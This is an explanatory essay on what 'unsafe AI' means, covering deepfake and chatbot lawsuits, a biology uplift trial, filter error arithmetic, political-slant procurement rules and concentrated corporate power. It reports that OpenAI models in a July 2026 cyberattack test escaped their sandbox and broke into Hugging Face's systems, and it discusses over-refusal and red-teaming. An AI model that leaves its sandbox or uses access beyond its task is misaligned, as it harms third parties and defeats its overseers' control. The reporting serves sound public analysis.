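In the United States, the dispute is mostly in the courts. A class action filed in California on January 23 accuses xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). On July 30, a federal judge in California let women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

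Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23 under consumer-protection law, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

The two sides disagree about who caused the harm. Virginia alleges that Musk and colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company blames the users. In a statement quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), it calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says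 that the people who made it deliberately broke the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. It also says that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. xAI had sued one such user in July, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

The evidence doesn't fit the company's account very well. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people after users told it the subjects hadn't consented, and telling it that doesn't circumvent anything. Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of this excuses the users, and a court could hold both them and the company responsible.

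Minnesota went further and regulated the tool itself. Since August 1, 2026, companies have faced a fine of $500,000 for each unlawful access or download if their app or website lets users make non-consensual sexualised images of people. xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports xAI's examples, including pictures of shirtless men and a satirical image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

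Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to suspend the law, most recently on September 4. He ruled that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, which leaves the free-speech question for later. The sumo wrestler example is a reasonable objection to loose drafting, but a weak defence of the pictures that prompted the law. A legislature could exempt satire without permitting those pictures.

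### Chatbots and minors

The person harmed by a companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, is usually the user. In Florida, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her teenage son killed himself. The suit alleges that Character Technologies marketed predatory chatbots to minors. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

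The companies had argued that a chatbot's outputs are speech, which the First Amendment protects even when it is harmful. According to Futurism, Conway answered that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots.) She was ruling only on whether the case could continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product or whether it caused the death.

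Causation is harder to prove here than in the Grok cases, where a fake nude is harmful in itself. A chatbot may exchange thousands of messages with a lonely teenager, most of them harmless when read separately, and the teenager may have been in danger before the first one. To show that the chatbot's messages caused the harm, a court would have to ask what would have happened without them. Researchers have to ask the same question about uplift.

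Legislators have avoided the question by regulating how the product behaves. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar law for users of all ages since November 2025. Britain relies on age checks for now. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes a separate Ofcom investigation into whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, keeps children from accessing pornography.

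### Biology novices with and without AI

On written tests, frontier models now do better than experts at planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial so far of whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025.

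The participants were 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol or teacher, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

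Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The models may therefore have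 helped noticeably or hindered slightly, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

The participants weren't very impressed by the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the belief that AI was helping fell among the participants who had access to it and rose among those who didn't.

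This is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If success could lead to an epidemic, such a doubling could matter a great deal, even if the chance of success remained small.

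The trial also provides little evidence about people with training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI has helped trained scientists more. A graduate student with AI might therefore be more dangerous than the novices in the trial.

The models are also old now. The newest that participants could use, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Errors in analysing DNA sequences held participants back, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer of them. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst a frontier model could do.

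Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skill or equipment, so a model's ability carries over to the real world more directly. The clearest recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI, its models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into another company's computers. Uplift, which compares what a person can do with and without a model's help, is an awkward measure of this ability because when a model can carry out an intrusion by itself, the person only has to want it done.

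### Testing safeguards

A safeguard can fail by letting a model answer a harmful request or by making it refuse a harmless one. Testers have to measure both failures, because a model that refuses everything would avoid the first and a model with no safeguards would avoid the second.

Testers usually check for the first failure by red-teaming, which means attacking a model the way an ill-intentioned user would. They have to decide how much this imagined attacker knows, what the attacker wants and how hard the attacker will try. Regulators can red-team models too. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to test Grok in February and March 2026 with its own accounts and devices.

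If a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice the attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from refusals and the developer may ban an account after a few attempts. Even so, a catch rate means little unless the tester also reports how many tries the attacker got.

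To check for the second failure, testers send harmless requests that look like harmful ones. The hospital's network defender might ask how an attacker would exploit a flaw in her servers, a question the attacker would also ask. When testers count the refusals, they may find that the model refuses more harmless requests than people expected.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

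| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The filter makes the right decision 99% of the time, yet only 95 of the 10,094 requests it flags, or 0.9%, are malicious. For each malicious request it stops, it also stops about 105 harmless ones. This happens because malicious requests are rare, not because the filter is especially bad. With so many harmless requests, even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

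Catching more of the malicious requests would hardly change this. If the filter caught all 100 and still flagged 1% of the rest, only about 1.0% of the flagged requests would be malicious. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 8.7%. A developer could also send every flagged request to a second check with the same error rates as the first. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, about 190 requests would stay flagged, nearly half of them malicious, but around 10 malicious requests would get through instead of 5. Two real filters would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

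Whether 105 wrong refusals are acceptable depends on what the filter prevents. That is a lot if the requests concern insults, but a developer could reasonably accept far more if they concern a pandemic virus, even though most malicious users would fail in the laboratory anyway. Some people who complain that safeguards censor AI are describing wrong refusals like these.

When abuse is common, a much larger share of the requests a filter flags are abusive. If one in ten requests to an image editor were abusive, the same filter would be right about 91% of the requests it flagged. TechSpot reports that Grok was producing thousands of "undressing" pictures an hour at the start of 2026. So the usual excuse for weak safeguards, that stronger ones would annoy too many innocent people, is much less convincing for Grok's image editor than for questions about biology.

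### When the model acts

In the examples so far, a model produces something and a person uses it. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools or computer access, can do harm without a person acting on their output.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and its other systems, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of the sandbox and then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI says the actions were unintended and the models were trying to solve the test problems.

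OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, because someone's systems had been compromised. OpenAI later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning they had pursued the test's goal in ways their developers didn't want.

This is arguably harmful output. A language model can only produce text or other data, and an agent acts because the software around it runs some of that text as commands. A filter can check those commands just as it checks answers. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the safeguards built for outputs would have worked here, and the problem was that OpenAI had switched some of them off.

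But most of the definition doesn't fit this incident. The tests were legitimate work and nobody made a harmful request, so a red team checking whether the models refused such requests wouldn't have found the problem. The incident wasn't content harm, because Hugging Face wasn't harmed by anything it read. It also wasn't uplift, which is an ability a model gives to someone, because no person was trying to break into Hugging Face. A command that is harmless inside a sandbox can also be a crime on another company's server, and a long series of commands can do damage that isn't apparent from any one of them.

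Defining "output" to include every effect of a model's commands would make the word cover nearly everything a model does, and would lead developers to the wrong remedies. Refusals and filters would still help, but agents also need limits on what they can access, monitoring by people or software, and a way to stop them. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter network access, better-confined test environments and more monitoring of the models' reasoning.

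It is clearer to say that a model can be unsafe because of its outputs or its actions. This distinction also matters in law. The Online Safety Act regulates services that people use, and Oregon and Virginia are suing over what companies told consumers. But OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so that model had no consumers.

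## Unsafe because outputs are censored or slanted

The voter in the earlier example asked for the best arguments on each side of a ballot measure and got a refusal. He thinks a safeguard meant to protect people from the model's outputs and actions harmed him instead. People who share his view call a model unsafe when it refuses lawful questions or slants its answers, because this leaves those who rely on it misinformed. They also object to the word "safety", since it can make a political choice look like a technical one that outsiders shouldn't question.

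Slant is harder to notice than refusal. The voter knows that the model refused him and can look elsewhere. If it had given him four good arguments for the measure and two weak ones against, he might have thought he had heard both sides. Regular readers of a newspaper usually know which way it leans, but a chatbot answers each person privately and uses the same calm tone for everything, so its users have little to compare.

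The fullest official statement of this view is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. In it, Trump argues that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that building "ideological biases or social agendas" into models distorts their outputs. He is most concerned about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he calls "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a phrase usually used by people who worry about extinction.

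He gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. A third said that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The pictures are the best evidence of the three. Users asked Google's Gemini model for pictures of historical figures and got inaccurate ones, and in February 2024 Google apologised and paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. The remark about the apocalypse is much weaker evidence, because one reply to a contrived question doesn't show much about how a model handles questions on tax or immigration.

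Trump's definition of DEI also goes beyond his complaint about accuracy. It covers suppressing facts about race or sex, which anyone who cares about truth would oppose, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both concepts and disagree about them, so a model that described their research accurately might still break the rule.

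### What the government asks of its suppliers

The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. Trump says in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
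- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Under the exception at the end, vendors can be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the model's specifications or its test results. So part of the neutrality principle is a rule against hidden slant. That answers the voter's worry about the lopsided list of arguments, at least for users who read the disclosures.

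The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, gave them instructions for carrying out the order on December 11, 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually called M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, the word "woke" appears in the memorandum only in the order's title, although David Sacks had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

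OMB requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (often called a model card or system card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can also ask for:

- system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters restrict
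- the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. They must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. If an agency ends a contract for this reason after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model. OMB's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

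The requirements don't apply to national security systems, which include intelligence and military systems. OMB says other policies govern those systems, but it encourages agencies to follow the requirements there where practicable. The exemption fits poorly with the argument for the order. If a slanted model can mislead voters, it can also mislead intelligence analysts, whose mistakes may do more harm.

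### How agencies have applied the principles

OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the government uses, signed an internal AI directive that day. GSA took much longer to settle the wording for its suppliers.

Its first attempt was a draft contract clause from March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was stricter than the order in some respects. The draft omitted the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. It allowed the government to test models with its own benchmarks and keep the benchmarks secret. It also barred models from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

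The ban on refusals would have been very hard to obey. GSA said nobody would have to retrain a model or alter its weights, but developers teach models to refuse mainly through training, so a model would still refuse after a filter was removed. In the same draft, GSA wanted suppliers to report any change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails". It apparently wanted to keep some guardrails while forbidding suppliers to decide what those guardrails should block.

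GSA revised the clause in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The June draft dropped the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI, but it required suppliers to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, while the March draft had required only commercial efforts. The government could still keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited bias as a reason to penalise a supplier.

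The Department of Energy wrote its own clause, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which forbids models from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. Suppliers must test for slant, fix it at their own expense and repeat the tests every year. If they don't fix a failure in time, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

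GSA issued its final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most of the language about unbiased principles. Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model put accuracy and objectivity first. GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule contracts in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

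| | Rule on neutrality | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation for dogmas "such as DEI"; judgments allowed if prompted or visible to the user | Develop the model according to the principles |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, without the exception | Make "commercial efforts" |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favour for any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | "Ensure" it, and repair bias at no charge |
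| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation for ideological dogma; DEI not named | "Ensure" it |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No separate ban on partisan judgments | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

A company selling the same model to both agencies therefore has to meet two different standards. The Energy Department's standard is harder to meet because it covers what the model does, regardless of what its developer intended. It can also conflict with truth-seeking. For example, a model that says vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint, but the department surely doesn't want it to stop saying so.

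### The federal risk framework

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House also published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on ensuring that frontier AI "protects free speech and American values". Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that many organisations use to manage the risks of AI, by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

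CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so NIST had little to remove on that subject. The framework does mention diversity, in a passage where NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they assess risks. That passage is about the people who do the assessing, so deleting it wouldn't directly change any model's answers. In the summer of 2026, a year after the instruction, the passage was still there, and NIST said a revised framework was in progress.

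The instruction shows how opposing sides can read the same text as a safeguard or a slant. Someone who worries about biased lending software might want a varied team to check it, because people tend to notice errors that affect them. Trump's supporters see the text as an official guide that teaches companies to build DEI into their products. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made a similar complaint about censorship seven weeks earlier, when he renamed the American safety institute.

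### Do models lean to one side?

Many early studies gave language models political questionnaires written for people. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method is unreliable, because models often gave different answers when they didn't have to choose from a list, and small changes of wording could also change the result. The method also differs from ordinary use, since few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

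For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans compare them in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgments. Participants thought that nearly all the leading models leaned left. Democrats thought so too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and participants saw less slant in them.

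This is good evidence that the complaint isn't confined to Republican politicians. But it measures how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts support one party's position. Likewise, instructing a model to be neutral can make an answer seem fairer without making it truer, for example by adding "on the other hand". The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have replaced them several times since.

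Testers can look for slant in a more controlled way with prompt pairs, which both OMB and the Energy Department mention. The testers write two requests that differ only in political side, such as one for a speech supporting a higher minimum wage and one for a speech opposing it, and compare the replies. If the model writes one speech without warnings and attaches three to the other, it has treated the sides differently, whichever side is right.

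### Does slant change anyone's mind?

A slant in a model's answers matters more if it affects what people believe. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hidden Persuaders* by having 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a chatbot over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

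That would be a large effect in a close election, but about 18 people moving from Trump to Biden could have produced it. Potter and colleagues also measured opinions right after the conversations, and opinions often drift back. Real voters also hear from friends, advertisements and opponents.

Other researchers have told models to persuade people, which better shows how much influence is possible. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters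 was about 10 points.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27% more. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

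Hackenburg and colleagues' result supports the idea behind truth-seeking, since a developer who trained a model to win arguments would probably also make it less truthful. It gives weaker support to the claim that today's models are misleading the public, because the big effects came from models that researchers had told to argue for a side. An ordinary chatbot that leans slightly left is doing something much milder, and how much that lean changes opinions over months of everyday use is still largely unknown.

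### Who decides what is neutral

The most practical objection to the order is that nobody agrees on how to test for neutrality. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of government contractors as saying that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Many of them resell or build on a model that another company trained. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to use widely available methods instead of undisclosed tests. Suppliers can't prepare for undisclosed tests, but disclosing the tests would let them train their models to pass.

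Supporters can reply that a test can be useful without defining neutrality, since prompt pairs check only whether a model treats two sides alike. But someone has to choose the pairs, and treating two sides alike isn't always right. Few people would want equally strong speeches for and against the claim that the Holocaust happened. A pair about the minimum wage is reasonable because informed people disagree about it. Choosing pairs therefore requires deciding which questions are open to informed disagreement, which is the judgment the test was meant to avoid.

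Civil-liberties groups worry more about who makes that judgment. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomes tests for bias but says she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to deal with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

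People outside the left have raised this objection too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment on GSA's March draft, warned that the government might end up choosing suppliers for "political compliance rather than technical excellence". It added that future administrations of any party could exploit the precedent. For example, a Democratic president could keep the wording and decide that scepticism about climate policy is the dogma that models must not promote.

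The government's best defense of the order is that it is acting as a customer. A department that hires a speechwriter can insist on a nonpartisan one, and civil servants who use a model to advise the public shouldn't pass on its maker's politics. The order also leaves vendors free to sell whatever they like to everyone else. But companies prefer to maintain one model for all customers, so a federal contract could also affect what the public gets. A company could avoid much of that effect by giving government users a different system prompt.

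### The First Amendment

The voter has no First Amendment claim against the company, because the amendment restricts the government. A private company may decline to answer him, just as a newspaper may decline to print his letter. The amendment may even protect the company's rules against officials who want to change them.

Companies can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. A state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views. A developer who writes rules about which answers a model should give arguably makes similar editorial choices. Opponents can argue that nobody at the company wrote or even saw the particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* about platforms that leave decisions to an AI. At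 an early stage of the Character.AI lawsuit, Judge Conway wasn't ready to treat a chatbot's words as speech, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

Another version of the argument rests on readers' rights instead of the company's. People have a right to receive information, so a law that forced models to drop a subject would restrict readers even if the models themselves had no speech rights.

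The government can still choose what it buys. But the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that it can't require grant recipients to adopt its views as their own. A rule about the answers that federal employees receive is probably allowed under that ruling. Punishing a company for what its model tells the public, or for what its executives say, would be much harder to defend, as the government found in its 2026 court fight with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts.

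### Refusals that prevent crimes

People who complain of censorship usually accept that a model should refuse to help a murderer. They would have a model answer lawful questions and allow it to refuse unlawful ones. But few questions are unlawful in themselves. Defenders and attackers ask the same questions about software flaws, and most of the biology that could help someone make a virus is legal to publish.

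A filter's many wrong refusals are therefore a drawback to acknowledge, but they aren't evidence of political slant. The remedy is a more accurate filter or a way to verify professional users, and neither has anything to do with ideology. GSA's March draft didn't distinguish refusals from political slant, so its ban on refusals would have covered a supplier's policy on bioweapons as well as its policy on political jokes.

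Distinguishing censorship from other refusals also helps people who object to slant. If every refusal counts as censorship, a company can cite the danger of bioweapons to dismiss all complaints, including the voter's complaint about the ballot measure. But that danger doesn't justify refusing to discuss a ballot measure, so the company would need another reason.

### Censorship that the state requires

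China has gone much further than the United States in regulating model outputs. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that undermines the state. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical tests for this. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

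The limit on refusals applies to questions that a model should answer, including ones about China's political system and history. A model that refuses to answer questions on those subjects fails the test, and one that answers them has to give an acceptable answer. The standard therefore discourages open censorship and encourages slanted answers, which users are less likely to notice.

The Chinese standard is called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. The standard is a clear example of a government using "safety" for political control, which critics of American safeguards fear.

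In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center is part of a government that competes with China, and its tests reflect an American view of which narratives are misleading. Answers to OMB's questions about foreign training and foreign rules would help an agency detect such influence, and would also show what a company had changed to comply with European law.

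Under both the American order and the Chinese rules, a government decides which ideas count as distortions, but the differences are larger. The American rules cover only the government's own purchases, while Chinese companies must follow their government's rules to serve the public at all. Suppliers, civil-liberties groups and a conservative think tank also criticised the American rules openly until GSA withdrew the parts they disliked most. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, however, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to discuss censored subjects.

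### One set of rules for hundreds of millions of people

American developers also write rules for how their models should answer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and both cover how to handle political subjects. Even if a company did this as fairly as anyone could, its staff would still have to decide which questions have two respectable sides, how strongly to state a scientific consensus, and when to mention facts the user didn't ask for. Each decision then affects the answers that hundreds of millions of people get.

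An editor makes similar decisions for a newspaper, but readers in a town with several newspapers can compare them. Only a few companies make the most capable models. If they all settle on similar rules, perhaps because they hire similar people or fear the same officials, switching models won't help the voter much. He may not even find out that the rules have changed.

This concentrates decisions in a few companies even when the rules are good, and the order does little about it. Disclosure would help people check a company's choices, but OMB requires companies to give the most revealing documents only to agencies that request them. Federal employees who get a slanted answer now have an official way to report it, and their agency can threaten to withhold payment. A voter who gets one can press the thumbs-down button, but the company decides whether the complaint is valid.

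## Unsafe because a few companies decide

The companies that judge complaints about their models' slant also decide whether those models are safe enough to release. The member of parliament in the imagined release objected to this. On this view, AI is unsafe because a few private companies make decisions that put many people at risk, and nobody outside the companies can overrule them.

Frontier developers decide what to train, when to release it, who gets access, which uses to refuse and how fast to go. Outsiders may not know there was a decision. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a written question and reply in the British Parliament, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether ministers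 had talked to their US counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, the minister who replied, described strong relationships with developers but didn't mention the pause.

Companies also disagree about what to refuse. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman contrasting OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's stricter safeguards. Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency.

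A company's decisions about speed affect how carefully it makes its other decisions. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to New York Times reporting that Görgen summarises in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026).

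### Market share, decisions and coups

"Concentrated power" can refer to three things. Market concentration means a few firms hold most of the sales, computing power or talent. Concentrated decision-making means a few people make decisions that affect many others, who can't check, contest or reverse them. A seizure of power happens when a person or group uses AI to unlawfully take control of a state or society.

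Only market concentration has a standard measure. Competition authorities square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000 (10 × 10²). US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify any market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. In her speech at the Bletchley summit, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) pointed to Nvidia's near-monopoly, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and data that only the largest companies control. She argued that the push for ever larger models increases demand for resources that few companies have. But she thought the most important problem was political, and said it is bad for democracy when a handful of private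 actors have outsized influence on economic and political institutions.

Market concentration and concentrated decision-making often go together, but they don't have to, as three imaginary cases show:

| | Market concentration | Concentrated decision-making | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning company is the only frontier developer | Complete | Yes, unless outsiders can overrule it | No |
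| Ten equal firms follow identical rules | Low | Depends on who wrote the rules | No |
| A public agency makes the same decisions | No private firm decides | Depends on courts, legislators and openness | No, but a president might find one easier |

A sole developer's good intentions make harm less likely, but they don't give anyone else a way to correct the developer's mistakes, and its next chief executive may be less scrupulous.

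If ten firms all refused the same requests, an official who looked only at market shares would see healthy competition, but a customer turned away by one firm would also be turned away by the other nine. If the firms are following a statute, the legislature made the decision and can change it. If their executives agreed on the rules privately, a few dozen people decided for everyone. If each firm arrived at the same rules independently, nobody decided for everyone, but the customer still can't get the request fulfilled by another firm.

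This case is becoming less hypothetical. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The companies would fund it. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the body American brokers use to regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because it is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the new body would have no government agency overseeing it.

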